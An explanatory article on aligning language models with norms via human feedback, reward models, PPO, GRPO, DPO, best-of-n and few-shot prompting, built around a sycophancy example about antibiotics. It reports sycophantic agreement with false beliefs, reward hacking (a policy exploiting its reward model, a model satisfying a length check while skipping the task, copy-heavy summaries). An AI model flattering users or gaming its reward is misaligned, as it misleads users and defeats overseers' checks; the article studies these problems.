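# Aligning language model outputs with norms through human feedback and small sets of examples

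## What does it mean to align a language model's outputs with a norm?

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Companies that build chatbots and other products on these models want answers that are honest, helpful and harmless, not just likely. Standards like these are norms, whether they are written down or only implied by which answers people approve of. Aligning a model's outputs with a norm means changing the model, or its input, so that its responses meet that standard. Developers do this mainly by training the model on human judgements about which outputs are better, or by showing it a few examples of the behaviour they want.

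A user might tell a chatbot that antibiotics cure the common cold and ask it to agree. The user is wrong, because viruses cause colds and antibiotics act on bacteria. The norm is to correct the false belief politely. A reply can break this norm by agreeing or by lecturing.

### Why a text predictor is not yet an assistant

A base model is a language model that has learned only to predict text, before any training to behave as an assistant. Its training rewards only probable continuations. The most probable continuation of the antibiotics message depends on the kind of page the message resembles. It would be a correction on a medical advice site and agreement on a forum of like-minded people. Sometimes it is more text from the same user. None of these is a mistake by the standard used in training.

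In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) called the objective of "predicting the next token on a webpage from the internet" (a token is a word or part of one) misaligned because it differs from the objective of following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, write that models with no training beyond this objective often behave erratically and are poor at following instructions.

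The benchmark *TruthfulQA* (2021) measures honesty with 817 questions, in 38 categories, that test whether models repeat common human falsehoods. The best model at the time, the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged helpfulness, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. Its answers to the other 42% were both false and informative, which is worse for a user than an evasion. These models are old, and the benchmark includes questions selected because GPT-3 did badly on them, so the 58% doesn't estimate everyday accuracy. The finding that larger models were less truthful than smaller ones is more revealing, because increasingly good imitation of what people write could explain it, but a lack of knowledge would not.

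### Preference, norm and behaviour

What raters prefer, what a written norm requires, and what the model does are different things, though discussions of alignment often conflate them. Suppose a rater, usually a paid contractor who judges a model's outputs, sees two replies to the antibiotics message. The first agrees warmly and adds a tip about honey and tea, while the second states flatly that antibiotics do nothing against a cold. The rater picks the first. The rater may share the user's belief, have liked the tip, or have found the second reply curt, so the choice is not evidence that the rater thinks chatbots should confirm falsehoods.

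In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that common training methods confuse judgements about a specific norm ("which reply is more honest?") with overall preferences ("which reply do you like better?"). In their view, people construct preferences from reasons and values, and these preferences shift with context, which makes them a poor target for a system with many uses. They propose instead to align each system with standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and to have the people affected negotiate those standards. They present this as a research agenda, not a decisive argument. Someone would still have to judge whether a given correction is polite, but developers would ask that person about politeness instead of which reply they like better.

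While collecting training data, Ouyang and colleagues had their raters put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluation, they asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because that was what the researchers "really care about". The "human preferences" in such a dataset therefore depend partly on the instructions given to raters. Ouyang and colleagues also note that these preferences are those of a specific group, mostly the hired raters and the researchers.

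Some developers have written long documents, called model specs or constitutions, that set out how a model should behave and why. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company's spec combines hard rules, which no user can override, with defaults, which users can. The defaults include truthfulness, which only an explicit instruction can set aside, and avoiding sycophancy (flattery, or agreement at the expense of accuracy). These defaults cover the antibiotics case, but applying them takes some judgment. A request for dialogue for a character who believes in antibiotics is an explicit instruction, but a user who writes "just agree with me" may only want reassurance, so someone has to interpret the request. The spec addresses such borderline cases partly through examples, which usually include one compliant response and one that breaks the rule. In one example,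 a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and the response that breaks the rule opens with ethical questions instead of a plan.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models puts more weight on judgement. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith grant that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot, but they prefer to cultivate values that can adapt to situations rule-writers did not foresee. They also distinguish helpfulness from "pleasing the user", and the antibiotics case depends on that distinction.

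Neither company presents its document as a description of what its models do. OpenAI calls the spec a target and gives several reasons why behaviour departs from it. Training may lag behind the latest version of the text, or may accidentally teach something that contradicts it. No training covers every situation that arises in use. A model can also produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in a new situation.

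Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, measured this gap for OpenAI's models. They wrote 596 short test conversations covering 225 clauses of the spec, each with a rubric briefly stating what compliance means in that case. An AI grader scored every response from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, complied on 72% of the prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. Part of the rise is an artefact, since the spec changed after the older models were trained. The prompts are everyday requests with no attempt to trick the model, and the scores weight trivial and grave clauses equally. The grader was GPT-5 Thinking, the highest-scoring model. Guo and Wolfe checked the rubrics against human labels on sample responses, which makes gross errors unlikely, but the grader could still favour its own reading of the spec.

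### Examples, comparisons and rewards

Post-training is everything developers do to a model after building the base model. Its simplest ingredient is the demonstration, a prompt paired with a response that shows the desired behaviour. In the antibiotics example, a demonstration would pair the message with a friendly reply explaining why the drugs will not help.

Developers can put a few demonstrations in the prompt before the user's message, which is called few-shot prompting. This leaves the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) unchanged, so the demonstrations affect the model only while they are in the prompt. Developers can also train the model on the demonstrations, raising the probability it gives to the responses shown. This is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and its effect stays in the weights.

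Judging responses is often easier than writing good demonstrations, which takes skill and time. In a preference comparison, a rater sees two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Even thousands of comparisons cover only a tiny part of what a model might write, so developers use them to train a second model, called the reward model. It gives any response a numerical score meant to predict what raters would favour. The language model then produces responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The language model being trained is called the policy, which means a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. For example, if the policy flatters the antibiotics user three times in ten and corrects the belief the other seven, training changes those odds. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or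 RLHF.

As Dung and Mai point out, RLHF assumes that raters recognise good performance when they see it and that the reward model represents their preferences faithfully. The first assumption fails when a rater believes antibiotics work against colds, and the second fails when the reward model has mostly learned to reward warmth, even if every rater knows the facts.

### From video games to chatbots

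Before the method was applied to language models, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used it to train agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long and chose the better one, and a reward model learned from their choices. The agents needed feedback on less than 1% of their interactions with the environment, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. Part of the appeal was that people can recognise a good backflip without being able to demonstrate one on a robot's body. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) combined preferences with demonstrations. In seven of nine games, the resulting agent beat one that only imitated the demonstrations.

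*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the approach to text. For continuing a passage in a given style, 5,000 comparisons were enough for people to prefer the trained model's output to the original model's 86% of the time. Summarisation used 60,000 comparisons and went less well. The models became what the paper calls "smart copiers", copying whole sentences from the source article. Raters preferred these summaries even to human-written ones. They had been told to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and some may have used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. Ziegler and colleagues rightly concluded that when the same group of raters supplies both the training data and the evaluation, a good result shows that the model fits those raters' judgments, but not whether the ratings capture what people care about.

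Over the next three years, researchers took different approaches. Stiennon and colleagues returned to summaries in 2020, working more closely with their raters. In 2021, Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned models on a small dataset written to express chosen values, without using a reward model. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues combined demonstrations, comparisons and reinforcement learning to train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows a wide range of instructions.

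### What a developer does in 2026

Current practice mixes these methods and adds AI judges, which apply written criteria to far more responses than people could read. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one such mixture in unusual detail. Beam is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it. Reflection first trained two "teacher" models from the same starting point, one for coding and other work with tools, and one for conduct. It then trained Beam to match the teachers' word-by-word probabilities on text that Beam had generated.

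The conduct teacher's norms are ranked. Safety and the model's identity as an AI assistant rank highest, as invariants that no instruction may override. Accuracy and following instructions come next, as commitments, and helpfulness is a default for when nothing else applies. The ranking leaves the antibiotics case partly open, because accuracy and following the user's request that the model agree have the same rank.

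Training starts with demonstrations. More than half of them, by count, are coding, science and similar material shared with the other teacher. Few are aimed at a particular norm, with 1.6% concerning safety and 0.9% teaching the model to decline a factual question when it does not know the answer. These are meant to make a behaviour occur at all. The model at first rarely declined, and reinforcement learning cannot reward a response that the policy never produces.

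The reward then takes a different form for each norm:

- For constraints such as a length limit, a short program checks the response. A judge must also confirm that the response deals with the request, because with the program alone the model met the constraint and skipped the task.
- For long sets of instructions, a judge applies about 22 written criteria per prompt, and the response earns a reward only if it passes them all.
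- For factual questions, a correct answer earns 1, declining earns 0.5 and a wrong answer earns 0, so guessing pays only when the guess is more likely right than wrong.
- For helpfulness, a generative reward model (a language model that acts as judge) compares the response with a fixed reference answer on nine attributes. These include correctness and a tone that is neither sycophantic nor condescending, which together come close to the norm in the antibiotics case.

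People still set the standard for that last judge. Every two weeks Reflection collected fresh ratings on 200 to 300 prompts, with five annotators for each pair of responses, and used them to recalibrate its judges. The annotators' preferences shifted during the project. When comparing early versions of the model, they cared most about whether a response covered everything, but with later versions focus mattered more. Ratings on separate attributes mostly rose and fell together, and one underlying "quality" factor correlated at 0.95 with overall preference. Reflection takes this as support for training on a single score. It could equally mean that annotators who like a response rate it higher on every attribute, in which case asking about each norm separately reveals less than Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would hope.

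In Reflection's first attempt, scores peaked early and then collapsed as the policy learned to exploit its reward model. Reflection thinks only new human labels on the model's latest outputs can reliably catch this. With the final recipe, the automated judge predicted that Beam would beat a rival model, GLM-5.2, in 56.5% of comparisons, and Beam won 56.3% with human raters. Training the model to ask simulated customers for missing details also made it ask needless questions in ordinary conversation, until Reflection added a penalty for them.

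Reflection uses a written norm, its safety policy, to produce safety training data. A model with the policy in its prompt drafts responses, a judge discards those that help with harmful requests or refuse harmless ones, and another model rewrites the reasoning so that it no longer recites the policy. Reflection then removes the policy from the prompt and trains on the remaining responses, so that the model must apply the policy without being shown it. On the company's own conversational tests, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones.

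## How does human feedback become a change in the model?

RLHF has four steps: sampling responses, collecting comparisons, fitting a reward model and optimising the policy. Other methods, such as DPO and training on AI feedback, each replace one of these steps. The antibiotics example is small enough to work through with numbers.

### What raters see

The responses usually come from the model the developer is about to train, which has already had supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations. The model picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so one prompt can yield many different responses. Lambert stresses in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, that the comparisons should cover responses from the current model or closely related models. Models write differently, and the reward model will later score responses from the model being trained.

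For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and collected rankings for some 33,000 prompts. A rater saw the responses to a prompt one at a time, scored each from 1 to 7, and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. The rater then ranked all four to nine responses, with ties allowed, so one ranking gave up to 36 pairwise comparisons.

The norm gets into the data through the instructions to raters. Ouyang and colleagues published an excerpt from the instructions for their final evaluations, and it covers a case much like the antibiotics one. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, a response should refute the premise rather than say that the matter is "not totally clear". By that rule, a reply that hedges about antibiotics is worse than one that corrects the user. Raters could favour a much more helpful response over a slightly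 more truthful one, except in high-stakes domains such as medical advice, so a friendly tone would not make up for a false statement about antibiotics. The raters who labelled the training data put helpfulness first, so they might well have ranked the same replies differently.

Lambert describes scales on which raters can mark one response as slightly or much better than another, but before training, developers commonly reduce these ratings to which response was preferred. Raters also choose only among the responses they are shown. A rater who sees one reply that agrees about antibiotics and one that hedges will probably choose the hedge, and the dataset then records it as the preferred reply. Raters also respond to features they weren't asked to judge, such as length, formatting and the opening words. Lambert leaves open whether the person who wrote a prompt should judge the replies to it.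 Someone who believes in antibiotics may prefer the reply that agrees.

The resulting labels are noisy. Any two of the raters who produced the InstructGPT training data agreed about 73% of the time.

### From comparisons to a score

The usual way to turn noisy choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each response a score r and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the gap between their scores:

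P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance. A gap of 1 means about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%.

Suppose the model has three possible replies to the antibiotics user: it can agree with the belief, hedge, or correct it. If raters prefer the hedge to agreement 73% of the time, and the correction to the hedge 73% of the time, then scores of 0 for agreement, 1 for the hedge and 2 for the correction fit their choices. These scores predict that raters will prefer the correction to agreement 88% of the time. If real raters prefer it at a different rate, no set of scores fits all three comparisons exactly.

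Only the gaps between scores matter, because adding the same number to every score leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues shifted all scores so that their human-written demonstrations averaged 0. A gap measures how consistently raters choose one response over another, not how much the choice matters. If 88% of raters prefer a reply without a typo, and 88% prefer a reply without a dangerous error, the two gaps are equal.

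The reward model is itself a language model, with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. For each comparison, the training loss is

−log σ(r(preferred) − r(other))

The loss is 0.13 if the preferred response scores 2 points higher than the other, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss. If 73% of raters prefer one response and 27% prefer the other, the average loss is lowest when the first scores 1 point higher, so disagreement limits how far apart the scores move. If the raters are unanimous, widening the gap always reduces the loss.

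Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, even for a policy with 175 billion, because training larger reward models could be unstable. At first they shuffled all the comparisons together, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data because each response appeared in several pairs. Training on all the pairs from a prompt together fixed this. In a separate test, they divided the raters into five groups and trained reward models on four at a time. The models predicted the choices of the raters they had learned from 72.4% of the time and the choices of the group left out 69.6% of the time, about as well as one rater's choices predict another's.

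### The target of the training

Training the policy on reward alone would push it toward whatever response scores highest, including responses that score highly by mistake. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which they call the reference policy, π_ref. The policy π should maximise

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the responses y that the new policy generates for a prompt x. It is 0 for an unchanged model and grows as the policy favours responses that the reference policy rarely gives. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and keeps the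 responses varied.

This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Each response keeps its starting probability, multiplied by exp(r/β). Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the starting model agrees with the antibiotics user half the time:

| Reply | Starting probability | Reward | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.5 |
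|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 0.50 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Hedges | 0.30 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Corrects | 0.20 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

With β = 1, the three products are 0.50, 0.3 × e = 0.82 and 0.2 × e² = 1.48. Dividing each by their sum, 2.79, gives the fourth column. Halving β squares each multiplier, so most of the probability goes to the correction.

Even with β = 1, the model still agrees with the false belief almost one time in five. A policy that always corrected the user would earn the full reward of 2, but its KL divergence would be log 5, or 1.61, leaving a total of 0.39. The unchanged model does better, with an average reward of 0.70 and no penalty, and the solution in the table reaches 1.03. The objective therefore balances the raters' judgments against the starting model's behavior, and a larger β keeps the trained model closer to the starting one.

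The formula also shows why demonstrations usually come first. Multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero, and a response with a probability of one in a billion will hardly ever appear in the samples used for training. Reflection ran into this problem when its model almost never declined to answer a factual question.

### PPO and GRPO

Nobody can compute this solution directly for a real model, because Z(x) is a sum over every text the model could write. Developers instead sample responses and adjust the weights a little at a time. According to *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026), any policy falls short of the best possible value of the objective by exactly β times its KL divergence from the solution. A policy that always corrects the antibiotics user, for example, falls 0.64 short. Any adjustment that improves the objective must therefore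 bring the policy closer to the solution.

The standard algorithm has been proximal policy optimisation, or PPO. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and each token receives its share of the KL penalty. Another network, the value model, estimates how much reward to expect given the text so far. The difference between the actual and the expected reward is the advantage. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely. It also limits each update. Once a token's probability has moved a set fraction from its value at sampling (20% for InstructGPT), moving it further in that direction no longer improves the training objective. The policy then writes new responses, and the cycle repeats.

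The comparison with the expected reward explains what happens to the hedge in the table. At the start, the average reward is 0.70, so the hedge's reward of 1 is higher than expected. Once the average rises above 1, the same reward is lower than expected, and PPO makes the hedge less likely.

Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02. In the exact solution, a reward gap of 1 between two responses would then multiply the odds between them by e^50, a number with 22 digits. Training almost certainly ended far short of this, so when the developer stops training matters as well as β. They also found that PPO alone made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation. They reduced these losses by mixing in training on ordinary text prediction.

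The value model is typically about as large as the policy, so it adds substantially to the memory and computation PPO needs. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematical model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which removes the value model. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the expected reward. To calculate each response's advantage, it subtracts this average from the response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If four replies to the antibiotics user receive rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 2, the average is 0.75 and the advantages are about −0.9, −0.9, 0.3 and 1.5. If all four receive the same reward, the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per question. DeepSeek later used GRPO for its general-purpose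 model V3, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes.

GRPO has a different target from PPO, as well as needing less compute. In *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, Vojnovic and Yun (2025) worked out where the policy would settle if training ran until it stopped changing, ignoring the limit on step size. The resulting policy differs from the exponential solution. Dividing by the standard deviation stretches small differences in reward and shrinks large ones. The way GRPO estimates its penalty also makes the penalty act like a KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference policy to the new one.

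Vojnovic and Yun prove that, with two possible answers and very large groups, the better answer ends up with a probability of at least 1/(1 + β²), however small its lead. With β = 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, this minimum is 99.8%. Under the exponential solution with the same β, a lead of 0.01 would move an even split only to 56% against 44%.

This hardly matters for mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong. It could matter a good deal for a norm such as politeness, because a trivial difference in tone may change the policy as much as a factual error. Real prompts have far more than two possible answers and real training stops early, so the effect is probably milder in practice. Developers who want the usual target can skip the division by the standard deviation and reweight the penalty to match the ordinary KL divergence, two changes that Vojnovic and Yun also give.

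### Picking the best of several samples

A developer with a reward model can get much of the same effect without changing the language model's weights. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact probabilities. With n = 4, the antibiotics user sees agreement only if all four samples agree, which has a probability of 0.5⁴, or about 0.06. The user sees a correction if at least one sample is a correction, which has a probability of 1 − 0.8⁴, or 0.59. The hedge gets the remaining 0.35. The average reward is 1.53. An exponential solution with the same KL divergence from the starting model would average about 1.55, only slightly more.

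Researchers had long used the formula log n − (n − 1)/n to estimate how far best-of-n moves from the starting model. Beirami and colleagues showed that it is only an upper limit. For n = 4 it gives 0.64, while the true figure in the example is 0.56. The formula's value can far exceed the true figure when one response is very likely, because drawing the same response repeatedly changes nothing.

*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proved that best-of-n and the exponential solution become nearly the same for long responses. The proof assumes that each token is independent of the ones before it and that the reward is a sum over tokens. Neither assumption holds for a real chatbot, so the proof suggests why best-of-n does well in experiments but doesn't guarantee that it will.

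The drawback is that every answer takes n times as much computation to write. Some developers do this extra computation only once, using the winning responses as demonstrations for further fine-tuning. According to Beirami and colleagues, Meta did this for Llama 2.

### Training on the comparisons directly

DPO removes both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues began with the exponential solution and solved it for the reward:

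r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

In words, a response's reward is reflected in how much training changes its probability. The table shows this for β = 1. The correction's probability rose from 0.20 to 0.53, and the logarithm of the ratio of new to old is 0.97. Agreement's probability fell from 0.50 to 0.18, which gives −1.03. The two logarithms differ by 2, which equals the gap between the two rewards.

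Z(x), the part that nobody can compute, is the same for every response to a prompt. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the gap between two rewards, so Z(x) cancels out. Rafailov and colleagues could therefore put the policy's own probabilities where the reward model's scores used to be. With y_w for the preferred response and y_l for the other, the DPO loss for one comparison is

−log σ( β log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) )

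At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. Each update pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the other down, most strongly where the policy's implied ranking contradicts the rater's. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the model could degenerate. With it, DPO matched or beat PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and answering single messages. Their largest models had 6 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

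DPO is much simpler to run, but it learns from a fixed set of compared responses without generating new ones. Its loss depends only on the difference between the two log ratios, so it can fall while the preferred response becomes less likely, as long as the other one drops faster. The lost probability then goes to responses that no rater has compared. In their statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) conclude that neither approach is always better. In their reading of the theory, a separate reward model can have the advantage when comparisons are scarce or the assumptions about raters are wrong. DPO is most attractive when the policy itself can represent the raters' preferences well.

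### Changing the source of the reward

The training objective does not require the reward to come from people. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model makes the comparisons, and the later training steps can stay the same. The norm is then a text given to the judging model instead of a set of instructions to contractors.

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, was an influential early version. Liu and colleagues describe two stages. In the first, a model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt, criticises its answer using written principles, and revises it. Developers then use the revised answers as demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning. In the second stage, the model writes two answers to each prompt, and an AI judge picks the better one. Developers train a reward model on these choices, as they would on human choices. If one principle were to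 correct false beliefs politely, the first stage would replace an answer that agreed with a false belief about antibiotics with one that corrected it, and the second would make such corrections more likely.

The savings are large, and Liu and colleagues report that AI feedback has matched human feedback on summarisation and dialogue. But the AI judge's biases enter the reward, so many developers still use some human labels to check it. According to Lambert, developers have not made public how they divide the work between people and AI for the latest models.

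A rubric breaks the judgment into smaller questions. For the antibiotics message, a judge might check whether the reply avoids endorsing the false belief and whether it says plainly that antibiotics do not work on viruses. With one point for each check, agreement gets 0, the hedge 1 and the correction 2, the same rewards as before. Under an all-or-nothing rule like Reflection's, a reply might get 2 points for passing both checks and 0 otherwise, so the hedge would score no better than the falsehood. With β = 1, the probability of the correction then rises from 0.53 to 0.65 and that of the hedge falls from 0.29 to 0.13, but the probability of agreement also rises, from 0.18 to 0.22. The way a developer combines the criteria is therefore part of the norm, even though the wording of the criteria doesn't mention it.

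In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the answer, so no judge is needed. Liu and colleagues point out that such checks capture only a narrow kind of quality. They can confirm that code passes its tests, but not that a reply to a worried patient is kind.

### What the pipeline takes for granted

Dung and Mai point out that this method assumes raters recognise a good answer. In the worked example, if most raters shared the user's false belief, the rewards might be reversed, with 2 for agreement and 0 for the correction. With β = 1, the same arithmetic would then raise the probability of agreement from 0.50 to 0.78. Every step would have worked as designed, and the reward model's accuracy on new comparisons from the same raters would not reveal the problem. An AI judge that made the same error would cost less than human raters but cause the same problem.

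The pipeline also assumes that one score per response can represent everyone's judgment. As Liu and colleagues note, the standard Bradley-Terry model treats all raters as having the same preferences, apart from noise. The fitted gap between the correction and the hedge is 0 if half the raters always choose one and half always choose the other, but it is also 0 if no rater has a preference. A developer who looks only at rewards therefore cannot tell disagreement from indifference.

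Finally, the reward model has to be right about responses it has not seen. Its training data comes from an earlier policy, and optimisation then changes what the policy writes. Suppose the starting model has a fourth reply to the antibiotics message, a long, sympathetic one with dangerous, invented dosage advice, which it gives one time in a thousand. Raters would have scored it 0, but it is so rare that they never saw it, and the reward model gives it a 5. Its probability rises from 0.1% to 5% with β = 1, and to 62% with β = 0.5. Best-of-n carries the same risk as n grows, because the reply is chosen whenever it is sampled. That happens in 0.4% of cases with four samples and 63% with a thousand.

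## How well do a few examples in the prompt steer a model?

Few-shot prompting works by changing the text that the model continues. Suppose a developer puts three short conversations before the antibiotics message, and in each one an assistant politely corrects a user's mistake about another subject. A fourth polite correction is then a likely continuation, so even a base model becomes more likely to write one. The model samples from P(X|C) instead of P(X), where X is the continuation and C is the context, in this case the examples.

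Fine-tuning a model on examples has a different effect from putting the same examples in its prompt. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with counting. A model with the numbers 1 to 63 in its prompt predicts 64 next. A model fine-tuned on that list does not predict 64 at the start of a new text, but it will continue the pattern if someone else starts counting.

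### Fourteen sample conversations

Askell and colleagues at Anthropic tested how far a prompt alone could make a base model helpful, honest and harmless. For the prompt, two of them wrote 14 fictional conversations, totaling 4,600 words, with an assistant who is always polite, helpful and accurate. They wrote it before they had any tests to tune it to. The team then tried the prompt on models with up to 52 billion parameters.

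In one test, the model had to favour the more helpful, honest or harmless response in each of about 200 pairs. The prompt raised accuracy, and larger models did better with it. Harmlessness improved too, although the assistant in the sample conversations never refuses a harmful request. The models had apparently inferred a character from the examples and extended it to situations the examples did not cover. Larger models wrote more toxic text without the prompt, but the prompt reduced it, and the reduction grew with model size when the opening text was itself toxic. An automated detector scored the toxicity, and such detectors have known biases.

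The results on honesty are harder to interpret. The models scored best in this category, which Askell and colleagues found "a bit ironic" because the same models made things up in conversation. On *TruthfulQA*, a benchmark of common falsehoods, the prompt had only a slight effect, even on the largest models. Using some of the benchmark's own questions as examples helped far more. Showing the model how a good assistant behaves in general therefore did less to improve honesty than giving it examples of the specific mistake to avoid.

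The prompt made small models worse at programming, probably because it confused them, while the two largest models improved.

### Training the prompt into the weights

A 4,600-word prompt takes up room in the context and adds computation. Askell and colleagues therefore introduced context distillation, which trains a model to behave without the prompt as it would with it. The loss is

KL( p₀(X|C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

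Here p₀ is the original model with the conversations C in its prompt, and p_θ is the model being trained, without them. Both are given the same passage X, and training moves p_θ's probabilities for each next token toward p₀'s. The passages come from a large body of ordinary text, so p_θ does not simply memorise the 14 conversations.

Distillation reduced toxicity about as much as the prompt did and matched the prompt on many of the other tests. Contractors who compared the two versions in conversation preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time. Askell and colleagues call this weak evidence that distillation made the model slightly worse.

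Developers still use context distillation. Reflection's safety training, which removes the policy from the prompt, is similar. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) trains the model on text it writes itself, instead of text from the prompted model, and applies the method to prompts for medical and safety tasks. This method outperformed the older form of distillation on mathematics and text games.

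### Three examples against a tuned model

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) made a much stronger claim for prompting in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They had found that tuned and untuned models mostly favour the same next token, and asked whether a good prompt could replace tuning. Their prompt, URIAL, starts with general rules about being helpful, polite, honest and harmless, then gives three examples. It is the same for every user and is 1,011 tokens, or 671 words, long.

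The examples concern renewable energy, a detective questioning a suspect, and a user who wants to torture a friend for stealing money. Lin and colleagues rewrote the answers in the style of ChatGPT. Each answer starts by engaging with the question, usually lists numbered points, and ends with a short summary. The answer about the friend comforts the user, names the ethical problem, and suggests better ways to respond, whereas a plainer example would just refuse.

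GPT-4 scored responses to 800 ordinary requests from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness and factual accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 200 responses to harmful requests for safety. With URIAL, the base model Mistral-7B averaged 4.63, compared with 4.44 for its tuned version. Llama-2-70B averaged 4.74 with URIAL and 4.67 after RLHF. The smaller Llama-2-7B averaged 4.33 with URIAL, slightly below its tuned version's 4.47. However, it averaged only 2.90 with neither rules nor examples, and 3.18 with ordinary examples.

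The examples imitate the style of GPT-4's own model family, which may have raised the scores GPT-4 gave as judge. Human raters also supported the main comparisons, so the result is not due only to GPT-4's bias, but people may also like numbered lists and a friendly opening.

URIAL combines rules with examples, so its safety scores do not isolate the effect of the examples. Llama-2-70B scored 1.50 on safety with neither, and 4.88 with the rules and only the renewable energy example. Because that example has nothing to do with safety, most of that gain cannot have come from a demonstration of how to handle a harmful request. Examples mattered more for the weaker Llama-2-7B. Going from three examples to eight, including a new one about safety, raised its safety score from 4.29 to 4.97 but lowered every other score.

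### A harder test

In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tried URIAL on more base models, including the base version of GPT-4, which OpenAI let them use. Their benchmark was MT-Bench, in which a model answers a question and then a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores each answer from 1 to 10.

| Model | First turn, URIAL | First turn, tuned | Second turn, URIAL | Second turn, tuned |
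|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL scored higher than tuning only on the first turn, and only for Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B v0.1, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. From Llama 2 to Llama 3, the first-turn score rose by 0.10 with prompting and by 1.59 with tuning. The original claim seems to have been true of models whose tuning was still fairly weak.

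Part of URIAL's success also came from how Lin and colleagues generated text. They always took the most probable token and penalised repetition. With these settings, the base model Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn with no examples at all, and 7.00 with URIAL. When Zhao and colleagues let the model sample freely from its full range of tokens, quality dropped even with URIAL, while the tuned model's scores hardly changed. A prompt can make a reply that follows the norm the most probable one and still leave substantial probability on bad replies, which random sampling will sometimes pick.

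Zhao and colleagues then tested which parts of the examples mattered. Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.25 on the first turn without examples and 6.95 with the three from URIAL. The three answers without their questions scored 6.83, nearly as high. Much of the benefit therefore came from showing the model what a good reply looks like. Pairing the questions with answers from unrelated categories lowered the score to 3.73, well below the score without examples. With six examples, shifting each answer to the next question gave a score of 2.13, close to the minimum. By contrast, earlier research had found that random labels do little harm in classification tasks.

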